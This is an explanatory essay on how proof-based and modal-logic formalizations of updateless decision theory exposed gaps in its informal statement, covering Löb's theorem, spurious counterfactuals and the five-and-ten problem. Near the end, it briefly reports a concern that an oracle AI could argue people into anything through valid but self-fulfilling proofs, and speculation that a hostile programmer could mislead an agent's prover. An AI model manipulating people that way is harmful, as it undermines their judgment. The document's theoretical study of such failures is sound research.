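# What proof-based and modal-logic versions of updateless decision theory revealed about its informal statements

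## The informal theory and the logic needed to make it exact

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure, or the whole policy, that is best by its prior beliefs, without first updating those beliefs on what it has observed. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong as an alternative to causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on UDT, both theories judge an act by the beliefs the agent holds when it acts.

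Dai stated the theory in prose, with a few short programs as examples. From 2010 other researchers rewrote it as exact algorithms, first as programs that search for proofs about their own actions and then in provability logic, a modal logic with a symbol for "provable". Some of these algorithms chose badly in very easy problems. The fault could lie in the theory or only in the algorithms. Deciding which requires knowing what the prose committed Dai to and understanding the logic that replaced its vague parts.

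### Dai's statement of the theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. Dai's guiding question is what follows if S returns Y "instead of Z", where Z is any other string S might have returned on the same input.

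When S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X receives Y, and the consequences are easy to trace by following that program's execution. Dai calls these computational consequences. Logical consequences are a wider class. Suppose a program never calls S but calls S′, which has different code and always gives the same output. Choosing the output of S then also settles the output of S′. The link can also be partial. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs.

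The physical universe comes in as one more program, a world program, which runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in cares about several such programs. The full procedure then goes like this:

1. The programmer gives S a list of world programs and a utility function over the ways in which those programs might run.
2. On receiving X, S goes through the possible outputs. For each output Y it forms a probability distribution over the ways the world programs might run, on the supposition that S returns Y.
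3. S multiplies the probability of each combined run by its utility and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of Y.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The second step is harder than it looks, because no real agent knows everything that follows from its choice. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that tells the agent, in some unspecified way, what each choice would probably lead to. His post lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, along with faithfully translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He treats expected utility as a placeholder until someone solves the uncertainty problem.

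*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a formula for a later version of the procedure, in which the agent picks a policy, a mapping f from inputs to outputs, before it looks at its input. The expected utility of f is the sum, over all possible execution histories E, of M(f, E) times the utility of E. The formula is exact except for M, which stands for the intuition module.

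When a critic complained about this black box, Dai replied that other theories have them too, since evidential decision theory takes a prior as given and causal decision theory takes causal probabilities as given. The comparison only partly holds, because the axioms of probability constrain a prior. No accepted axioms cover how M should assign probabilities to what would follow if a program returned something that, as a matter of mathematics, it does not return.

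### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for theories of this kind is Newcomb's problem. LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem* credits it to William Newcomb. Philosophers learned of it from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, which *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) discusses at length. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the choice, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the chooser to take both.

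The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Nozick built the case so that two standard principles of choice would conflict. The dominance principle favors taking both boxes, since their contents are already in place and the second box adds $1,000 either way. But taking only the opaque box maximizes expected utility calculated with conditional probabilities. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one box is worth $900,000 on average and two boxes are worth $101,000. With these amounts, one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

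In the style of UDT the whole situation is a program. The later literature mostly calls the agent program A and the universe program U, and lets U return the resulting utility as a single number. With a predictor that simply runs the agent, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    if A() == "one box":        # the prediction
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    if A() == "one box":        # the choice
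        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

A occurs twice in U, so its output determines both the prediction and the choice. U returns 1,000,000 if A returns "one box" and 1,000 if A returns "two boxes". UDT therefore takes one box, and computational consequences are enough to derive that choice.

If the predictor instead runs its own program B, which has different code from A but always gives the same answer, U calls A only once. Dai's theory still recommends taking one box, because B's answer is a logical consequence of A's, but the agent has to work out that A and B agree. The informal theory leaves this task to the intuition module. Dai's own example, a coin-toss game with a predictor, also depends on the module. The conclusion that the agent pays $100 assumes that the module assigns a sufficiently higher probability to a prediction of payment if the agent pays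 than if it doesn't.

### The words that carry the weight

The phrase "instead of" is the hardest part of Dai's question to make exact. A is a fixed program, so it has exactly one output on a fixed input. If that output is "one box", the statement that A returns "two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like 2 + 2 = 5. The question of what would happen if A took both boxes is then about what would follow from that falsehood.

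*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show why counterfactual reasoning is hard for an agent that is part of its environment. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He is outside the game, so he can consider what each press would do. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function that takes her actions as input, and the action she will take is itself a fact about that environment. The paper adds that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't help her, because she sometimes has to reason about logically impossible suppositions.

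"Consequences" also needs a definition, and in Dai's version it means whatever the intuition module returns. The meaning of "best" depends on that definition. If the agent has probabilities, the best output is the one with the highest expected utility, but an agent that has only theorems about its actions needs some other way to rank them. Dai also puts no limit on what may count as a world program. The post allows a universe that rewards the agent only if the agent's source code has an even number of characters, and it is unclear what a decision theory could be expected to do there.

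The proof-based versions of UDT start by replacing the intuition module with formal proof. This makes the agent's reasoning exact, since a machine can check a proof. It also makes that reasoning subject to the limits on proof that Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb found.

### Programs inside arithmetic

An agent that proves things about itself needs access to its own source code. A standard trick called quining provides this without requiring the program to contain an infinite series of nested copies of itself. The programmer writes a text with a gap in it, plus a short routine that fills the gap with a quotation of the text. When the routine runs, it produces the program's entire source code. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to let an agent program and a universe program refer to each other.

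The proofs are usually carried out in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists its axioms. Seven govern zero, the successor operation (n + 1), addition and multiplication. The rest come from the induction scheme, which gives one axiom for each property the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a machine can always tell whether a given sentence is an axiom. It can therefore also check whether a given text is a proof, and list all proofs one after another.

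A theory of numbers can deal with programs because one can code programs, formulas and proofs as numbers. "A returns 'one box'" then becomes an ordinary statement about numbers. If A halts with that output, PA proves it, since the record of the run amounts to a proof. If a program runs forever, PA cannot always prove that it never stops.

In PA, as in the rest of ordinary mathematics, "if P, then Q" means only "either P is false, or Q is true". Logicians call this material implication. It suits mathematics well, because "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" should hold for every n, including 3 and 6, where the premise is false. But it also means that a false premise implies anything. Suppose A takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Then "if A takes two boxes, U returns 1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with 0 or fifty million in place of 1,000. If PA proves that A takes one box,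 it also proves all of these sentences. The English sentence "if I had taken both boxes, I would have got $1,000" is different, because it excludes other amounts even when the premise is false.

### True, provable and consistent

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, and therefore consistent.

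The notation □S means "PA proves S". It comes from provability logic, which *A primer on provability logic* recommends for studying agents of this sort. Gödel showed how to construct, for any property that the language of PA can express, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. For the property "is not provable", it gives a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds exactly when □G does not.

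If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because PA can verify any actual proof. By the equivalence, it would then also prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to the claim that PA does not prove G, G is true. But whether a truth is provable depends on the theory. Adding G to PA as an axiom gives a larger theory that proves G in one line but has an unprovable truth of its own.

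Gödel's second incompleteness theorem comes from running this argument inside PA. If ⊥ stands for a false sentence such as 0 = 1, then "not □⊥" expresses the consistency of PA. PA can carry out the argument above, so it proves that if PA is consistent, G is not provable, and so G holds. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA does not. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

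Someone who trusts PA can add its consistency as an axiom, which gives PA+1. Adding the consistency of PA+1 gives PA+2, and in general PA+n has n such axioms. Each theory in the series proves that the one below it is consistent, but none proves its own consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* has an exercise on the theory formed by instead adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, because PA cannot refute the added axiom, but unsound, because the axiom is false. So an agent with a consistent theory may still believe false things about proofs.

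### Löb's theorem

For any sentence S, □S → S means that if PA proves S, then S is true. Given that PA is sound, every sentence of this form is true. But Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves □S → S only when it also proves S. Graham Priest (2021), writing in *Inference*, stresses how odd it is that PA can prove so few of these true sentences.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
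- PA proves that if □(S → T) and □S, then □T.
- PA proves that if □S, then □□S.

Assume that PA proves □S → S. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which PA proves that L is equivalent to "□L → S", or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then S". The following argument then works inside PA.

1. L implies (□L → S). This is half of the equivalence.
2. Since PA proves line 1, the first two facts give: □L implies □(□L → S).
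3. By the second fact again, □L implies (□□L → □S).
4. By the third fact, □L implies □□L. With line 3, □L implies □S.
5. By the assumption, □S implies S. So □L implies S.
6. Line 5 is exactly what L is equivalent to, so L holds.
7. PA has now proved L, so by the first fact it proves □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 together give S.

Löb's proof resembles an older argument, Curry's paradox, but uses "provable" in place of "true". The paradox starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, then the conditional it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof avoids the paradox because the step from □S to S is not automatic, and line 5 has to introduce it as an assumption.

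For example, let S be 2 + 2 = 5. One would like PA to prove that S is not provable. Since PA disproves S, that claim is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". Patrick LaVictoire rewrites the claim this way in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* and then applies the theorem. If PA proved the conditional, it would prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable. Gödel's second theorem follows, because a theory that could prove its own consistency could also prove that it does not prove 2 + 2 = 5.

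The theorem also has a positive use, which matters most for agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* reports that Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. PA proves that if such a sentence is provable, then it holds, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence.

The same thing happens with programs. Let H be a program that searches through all the proofs of PA for a proof that H returns 1. If H finds one, it returns 1, and otherwise it searches forever. The search succeeds, although nothing in the code seems to decide whether it will. PA can prove from the code that if PA proves that H returns 1, then H returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that H returns 1, so the search finds this proof and H returns 1.

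The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that took up UDT, repeatedly returned to this theorem. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem shows the simplest form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. UDT requires an agent to treat its own output this way.

### What a formal version can turn up

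In a reply to reviewers that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published, a MIRI respondent said that formalizing an idea in code "helps vet the idea" and shows whether real problems arise in implementation. This vetting can produce different kinds of findings, which call for different responses.

- A choice that the prose had left open. Test: two exact versions both fit the wording and recommend different acts.
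- A failure that the prose had concealed. Test: every exact version that fits the wording makes the same mistake.
- A fault that belongs to the formalism alone. Test: the mistake goes away when someone changes the formal machinery and keeps the wording.

Dai's post gives no definition of logical dependence that would settle a disagreement in the discussion below it. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI, knowing that the two AIs will meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Neither AI can see the other's code. Dai held that the designers' decisions are logically independent, so each should build an AI that defects. Another participant answered that Dai had just applied the same reasoning to both designers, so their decisions depend very heavily on each other.

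It is harder to tell a failure concealed by the informal statement from a fault of the formalism. Suppose an agent built on PA chooses badly because it cannot prove that PA is consistent. If the same agent does well with PA+1, the fault was in the choice of axioms. If it also fails with PA+1, PA+2 and methods that do not use proof, there is reason to suspect the informal statement. That suspicion cannot be confirmed this way, since nobody can try every version, and a single version that fits the wording and chooses well would show that the informal statement was not at fault.

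Dai's intuition module makes the informal theory look easier to defend than it is. Whatever goes wrong, a defender can say that a good module would have judged the consequences correctly, but that reply is weak until someone specifies what a good module computes.

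## Defining "what would happen if I did this" by proof search

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced Dai's intuition module with a search for proofs. Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, set the problem in a deterministic world. Neither the agent program A nor the universe program U takes any input, and A has the source code of both, so it has all the facts. Whoever writes A must make it get a high value from many different universe programs, without knowing in advance which one A will face.

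Slepnev's agent works like this:

1. Go through all proofs up to a fixed length N.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "A() = a → U() = u", record a and u.
3. When the search is over, return the action recorded with the highest u.

The arrow is material implication, so each statement is an ordinary claim of arithmetic about two programs. "If I did a, I would get u" now means that the agent finds a proof of the implication within the limit.

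Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the earlier one and numbers the actions, with 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. If A() = 1, the program returns 1,000,000, and if A() = 2, it returns 1,000. Each calculation is a short proof that doesn't use the source code of A, so the search finds "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". If it finds no proof of a higher payoff, the agent takes one box.

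That "if" needs an argument, because the agent takes only one of the two actions. The implication about the other action has a false premise, so it is true whatever its conclusion. Something has to stop the search from also finding a proof of "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000".

### Why the agent takes one box

Slepnev's answer is that the implication with the highest utility cannot be one of those with a false premise, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it. Spelled out for Newcomb's problem:

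1. Let a be the action the agent returns and u the utility recorded with it. Then A() = a is true.
2. The agent found a proof of "A() = a → U() = u". If PA is sound, U really returns u.
3. U never returns more than 1,000,000, so u is at most 1,000,000.
4. The search found an implication that promises 1,000,000, so u is at least 1,000,000.
5. U returns 1,000,000 only if A returns 1. So the agent takes one box.

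The argument assumes that N is large enough for the short proof about one-boxing and that PA is sound. Consistency would be enough instead of soundness, because PA can prove what A and U actually return and would therefore be inconsistent if it also proved a false winning implication.

A reader of the post worked out what this means for the rejected action. Suppose PA proved two different utilities for taking both boxes, say 1,000 and 2,000. Then A() = 2 would imply that U returns two different numbers. Anything follows from a contradiction, so PA would also prove "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000". The agent would find that proof and take both boxes, which would make the premise true and PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent can work out the consequences of an action it will not take without reaching the contradiction that assuming the action implies.

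This guarantee has a limit. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calculates for a related agent that combining two proofs of length L takes a proof a few steps longer than 2L. The agent could therefore find two conflicting proofs near the limit N without reaching the proof that combines them. This does not change its choice of one box in Newcomb's problem, because it keeps only the highest utility it finds for each action. It would discard a spurious proof that one-boxing pays 0 in favor of the genuine proof that it pays 1,000,000. A participant in the discussion under Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) said that the genuine proofs "kill" the others.

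### What the agent cannot prove about itself

The argument for one-boxing is short and the agent knows its own code, but the agent cannot prove from the two implications alone that it will take one box. If it could, it could also prove that taking both boxes leads to anything at all. To prove that it will one-box, the agent would have to rule out a further proof that two-boxing pays more. There is no such proof because PA is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency.

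Strictly, the agent needs consistency only for proofs up to length N. PA can prove this by checking all of those proofs. It can also prove A() = 1 from the record of A's run, but that record includes the whole search, so it is far longer than any proof the search covers. Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) distinguishes what is true, what is provable, and what the agent can prove before it has to act. "A() = 1" is true and provable, but the agent does not reach the proof in time.

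PA has no proof of A() = 1 comfortably shorter than N, even by a clever shortcut. If it did, a few more lines would prove "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000", and the agent would take both boxes, contrary to what PA had proved. Nesov adds that learning the outcome early would cause the same problem. If the agent knew that U() = 1,000,000 and then proved "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", two-boxing would imply two different utilities, and so any utility. The agent must not know its action or its payoff until it decides. An outside observer with more time, or with a theory that includes the consistency of PA, can predict the agent easily.

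This ignorance causes problems in games between similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can prove that both players will choose alike, so it compares joint cooperation with joint defection and cooperates. Slepnev thought that even slightly unequal payoffs would break this, since the two players would no longer be running the same calculation. A participant tried to repair it with Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that the players choose alike. If S is provable, each player can prove that cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2, so each cooperates, so S holds. S would then follow by Löb's theorem. The argument fails because PA cannot prove that players who can find these proofs will cooperate. PA cannot rule out that a player might also find a proof that defecting yields 42.

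### Finding the agent's copies

In Slepnev's Newcomb program the calls to A are in plain view. A participant asked why the agent should bother with proofs at all, when it could replace each call with 1, then with 2, and compare the results. For this U the simpler method works just as well. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) shows it failing when the predictor runs its own program B, equivalent to A but written differently:

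```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000                          # transparent box
    box2 = 0 if B() == 2 else 1000000    # opaque box
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

An agent that substitutes only at the visible call treats B's output as fixed. If B returns 1, taking one box appears to pay 1,000,000 and taking both 1,001,000. If B returns 2, the payoffs appear to be 0 and 1,000. Taking both boxes seems better by 1,000 either way, which is the dominance argument for two-boxing. So the agent takes both boxes, B also returns 2, and the payoff is 1,000. If the proof-searching agent can prove A() = B() within the limit, it derives the same two implications as before, takes one box, and does better.

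Nesov concludes that a decision problem should not specify in advance where the agent has influence. U2 has no parameters, and its code fixes its output, just as A's code fixes A's. The agent has to work out from the two definitions how U2's output depends on its own. It can still be said to control U2, because it decides whether "A() = 1" is true, and if that statement is true, so is whatever PA derives from it about U2. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent acts wherever its decision has provable consequences, rather than from one given location. Nesov's wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the resulting theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of the intuition module.

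*Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* also defines "depends on" precisely. A function F from actions to utilities expresses how U depends on A if the agent can prove that U() = F(A()) and can prove the value of F(x) for each possible action x. There is at most one such function. If F and G both qualified but differed at x, then A() = x would imply two different utilities, which would lead to the contradiction described above.

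If the definition did not require a proof of each value of F, a function that ignores its input and returns whatever U returns would count. The requirement also excludes the faulty substitution in U2, where F(2) is either 1,000 or 1,001,000, depending on what B returns. An agent that has proved A() = B() cannot find out which value is correct without finding out its own action. So the definition picks out the dependence that runs through the predictor, even though U2 contains only one call to A.

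### True implications that mislead

Dai's module was supposed to judge the consequences of each choice, and a natural standard for such a module is that it should not assert falsehoods. Benja Fallenstein, who later worked on these questions at MIRI, showed in a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post that this is not enough. Fallenstein replaced the proof search with a function that assigns probabilities to statements, and let the agent maximize expected utility. One might rate such functions by how much probability they give to false statements. Now take this universe:

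```
def U():
    return 1000 if A() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose the function gives 99% to "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and 99% to "A() = 2 → U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, when it could have had 1,000. Both statements are true, the first because the agent does not take action 1, and the second because action 2 yields 5. The function is therefore nearly perfect if judged only by the truth of these statements. Someone replied that the intuition module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

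A different proposal in the same discussion failed for the same reason. It was to state the whole decision problem as axioms, with the agent's goal expressed by the axiom that the agent does not do b if A = a implies a higher utility than A = b does. In Newcomb's problem this correctly gives A = 1. But then A = 2 is false, so it implies anything, including a utility of a billion, and the same axiom rules out A = 1, which is a contradiction. Slepnev's program avoids this because it acts only on implications it has proved, not on every true one.

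"Would" therefore has to be defined in terms of provability. In Fallenstein's universe, PA proves from the code of U that action 1 yields 1,000, so the proof-based agent takes action 1. Dai's phrase "logical consequences" could refer about equally well to true implications or provable ones, and an agent that relies on one can act differently from an agent that relies on the other. The informal statement left this choice open, but formalizing it required choosing one.

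But plain provability admits too many implications. Because A halts, PA eventually proves which action A does not take, and therefore proves every implication from that action. The definition has to use provability within the agent's limit, so the meaning of "would" depends on how long the agent searches. Fallenstein noticed something similar about an agent that finds "A() = 1 → U() = 5" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". It gets 1,000, but the claim that it would have got 5 has no clear meaning beyond the search having found that theorem. There is also evidence that a proof is not always enough. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* constructs a case in which PA proves that one statement implies a second, and does not prove that it implies the second's negation, although intuitively the second is not what would follow from the first.

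One participant had hoped for something more independent of the agent. For comparison, the length of a route in the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) is the same whatever algorithm is used. The reply was that people outside the program can still compare agents by running U with each one and looking at what it returns. This is a way to score agents, but it does not tell an agent what would happen if it took each of its available actions.

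### What the code had to settle

A program needs details that prose can skip, such as which theory it searches for proofs in. Slepnev mentions the Peano axioms (PA) only in passing, and Nesov allows either PA or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The choice makes no difference for Newcomb's problem, since the proofs are elementary.

What the agent does when the search finds nothing matters more. Slepnev's post has no rule for this case, and a reply in the discussion suggests a random action or zero. The programs in Slepnev's earlier *AI cooperation in practice* did have a default. They return 0 if they fail to find a proof that they should return 1. A search that partly succeeds is more dangerous, because the 2010 agent ignores any action it has proved nothing about. If it proves only that action 2 yields 5, it takes action 2, even if action 1 yields 1,000.

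Dai's module would give a probability in such cases. One participant tried to recover these probabilities by letting the agent prove statements of the form "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is an unproved assumption, and giving more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X can be "false", which is very short and implies any utility. Someone else mentioned logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but nobody in the thread developed the idea. The 2010 agent uses only the highest utility it has proved and does not compute expected utilities.

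The proof search also has a length limit, which Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) later called a "magic constant" that the universe program alone does not determine. The limit must be at least as long as the genuine proofs, and about twice as long to keep the imagined consequences free of contradictions. Checking every proof up to that length is infeasible even for Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev never meant anyone to run the program. Nesov lists other ways to stop, such as a time limit or a set of statements any one of which ends the search. An agent with no limit must also stop somewhere, and it may stop at a spurious counterfactual, an implication that is provable only because the agent does not take the action.

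If an agent always searches up to its limit, the order of search affects its choice only when two actions tie, but if it stops early, the order can determine which action it takes. Nesov's 2012 post describes a contrived but correct prover that, in Newcomb's problem, lists "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" before anything else. An agent that acts on these statements takes both boxes, which makes both statements true. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) warns that a designer could cause the same failure without a contrived order, by starting with the actions that probably have shorter proofs.

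## The five-and-ten problem and proofs that make themselves true

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. But an agent that knows its own code and chooses by proof can validly prove "If I took the $10, I would get $0", and so take the $5. This statement is a spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the agent does not take the $10, and the agent does not take the $10 because it has proved the statement.

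The problem involves no predictor and no hidden copy of the agent, so nobody can blame the failure on those. Demski and Garrabrant write it as two programs that refer to each other by quining:

```
def A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "A() = 5 → U ..."
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
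    else:
        return 10

def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. To see why, let P be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of a sentence with x > y, since P is such a sentence, with x = 5 and y = 0. So A returns 5.
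3. Because A returns 5, U returns 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. Because A returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. A false premise implies anything, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of A and U, so PA can carry them out, which means that PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search finds a proof of P, and A returns 5.

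The agent searches only for a limited time, so "provable" strictly has to mean "provable within that time". Step 6 therefore needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. That version holds if the limit is large enough.

P is a roundabout way of saying that the agent takes the $5. The code of U shows that U returns 10 if A returns 10, so the second half of P can hold only if A does not return 10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* therefore restates the agent's rule as "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which doesn't refer to the value of the bills. An agent with this rule works like the program H described earlier, which searches for a proof that it returns 1 and returns 1 if it finds one.

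### Why the same argument does not yield the $10

The example also appeared in *Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018). Several readers asked why one couldn't reverse the argument to prove the mirror image of P, "A() = 5 → U() = 0, and A() = 10 → U() = 10". Eigil Rischel pointed out that if Löb's theorem also gave a proof of this sentence, PA would prove that the agent takes both bills, so PA would be inconsistent.

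The mirrored argument breaks at step 2. A proof of the mirror image does not make A return 10, because A returns 10 only if its search finds no proof that the $5 is better. Completing the step would require a proof in PA that no such proof exists alongside the proof of the mirror image, and that would have to rely on PA's consistency. After another reader replied, Rischel explained that the agent needs a proof to choose the $5 but needs there to be no proof to choose the $10.

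So the code favors the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default, and Demski confirmed in the discussion that the same reasoning would make the agent take the $10 if it checked for y > x first. A reader named Ian Televan denied that anything had gone wrong. He argued that the program never tries to find the action with the highest payoff, so returning 5 is not a mistake. Demski answered that an agent design should be judged by how well it does, and that somebody who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write this one. He added that something like it "was seriously proposed at some point".

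Fallenstein's note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, supports Demski here. Fallenstein compares agents by what they have to prove before they act. A satisficer needs only a proof that some action yields at least a fixed amount, say 7. It is safe from the problem because the one implication it relies on is about the action it then takes. Taking that action makes the premise true, so if the proof system is sound, the conclusion is true too. A maximizer compares actions, so it relies on implications about actions it will reject.

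Realistic agents can have this problem too, even though they usually can't prove that an action is the best of all. Fallenstein's example is the "meliorizer", an agent with a fallback action that it abandons only if it can prove that some other action does better. This design is sensible for an agent with limited time, but it is still vulnerable. With the $10 as the fallback, the meliorizer is essentially Demski and Garrabrant's agent.

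More thinking does not help such an agent. Once it takes the $5, every further theorem it proves agrees with what it did, and so does its experience, since it expected $5 and got $5. It never sees what the $10 would have brought. One reader wondered what the difficulty was, since people easily take the $10. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the $10 may also make absurd predictions about taking the $5, for instance that they would have to be blind. Those predictions are harmless because they concern the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd prediction concerns the better one.

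### A searcher that accepts only one proof

Slepnev built a concrete example in March 2012. He credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and says that Nesov and a participant called orthonormal asked for an exact version. In an earlier discussion, orthonormal had suspected that a hostile programmer could mislead the agent's inference module, which searches for proofs. The opponent's code would contain something like a Henkin sentence, which asserts its own provability, and this would lead the module to a spurious proof and prevent it from finding the genuine one. When asked how this would work, orthonormal conceded that it was speculation.

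In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent does not search for proofs itself to begin with. It receives a proof P and checks it. If P validly shows that some action is the best one, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it works out the problem in some other way. The obvious way to write this fails, because P would have to contain statements about A(P), and so contain itself with room to spare. Slepnev therefore adds a function Q that produces the proof, so that the proof can mention the short code of Q instead:

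```
def A(P):
    check whether P validly proves, for some a and u, that
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and
        A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u
    if it does, return a
    if not, choose an action in some other way

def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

This check is stricter than the one in the 2010 agent because the proof has to show both what action a yields and that no other action yields more. Participants in the discussion call a statement of this form a moral argument.

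Now let X be the statement "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, which quining again makes possible. The rest is similar to the argument about P:

1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of it and passes the proof to A.
2. A checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
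3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true.
4. The premise of the second half, A(Q()) ≠ 1, is false, so the second half is true too.
5. All this follows from the code, so the proof system proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.
6. So Q really does find a proof, A returns 1, and the payoff is 5.

Action 2 would have yielded 10. The agent checked correctly, its proof system is sound, and everything it got from Q was true and proved.

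Like X, the moral argument for action 2, "A(Q()) = 2 → U() = 10, and A(Q()) ≠ 2 → U() ≤ 10", is provable. It follows directly from the code of U, since U never returns more than 10. So the system proves that each action is best, in the only sense of "best" that A checks. Both statements are true, and they don't contradict each other because "A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5" concerns a case that never arises. A therefore can't decide which of the two to act on by checking for truth or validity.

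Nesov thought the setup was dangerous because it combines two features. Q rejects every natural proof and accepts only the spurious one, and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. Together they ensure that if the spurious statement is provable, it is true, which is all Löb's theorem requires. Nesov called Q's refusal "motivated skepticism" and was struck that it is enough to make the chosen statement true, when Q might have been expected to search forever. He also concluded that an oracle AI, meaning one that only answers questions, can argue you into doing anything if you take its valid arguments seriously.

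Q is hopelessly slow because it lists every proof in order. Slepnev asked whether a faster version could write down the self-referential proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had first tried to build Q that way and failed. A participant, gRR, sketched a possible construction, but nobody in the discussion checked it.

### How it could happen by accident

A prover that discards every proof but one is contrived, but Slepnev worried that an ordinary prover might end up with a similar bias. If U carries out a long and complicated computation before it returns the 10, the natural proof that action 2 is best has to cover that computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as short as before, because it relies only on the fact that the agent does not take action 2, not on what U would return if it did.

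Suppose a designer notices that proofs about action 1 tend to be shorter, and has the agent look for those first. If the agent acts as soon as it finds a moral argument for action 1, the Löb argument applies again. Assume that the spurious statement is provable within the time set aside for action 1. Then the agent finds either that proof or another moral argument for action 1, and in both cases it takes action 1, which makes the spurious statement true. The search order causes this failure, and would also cause it in the simple universe. The long computation only gives the designer a reason to choose that order.

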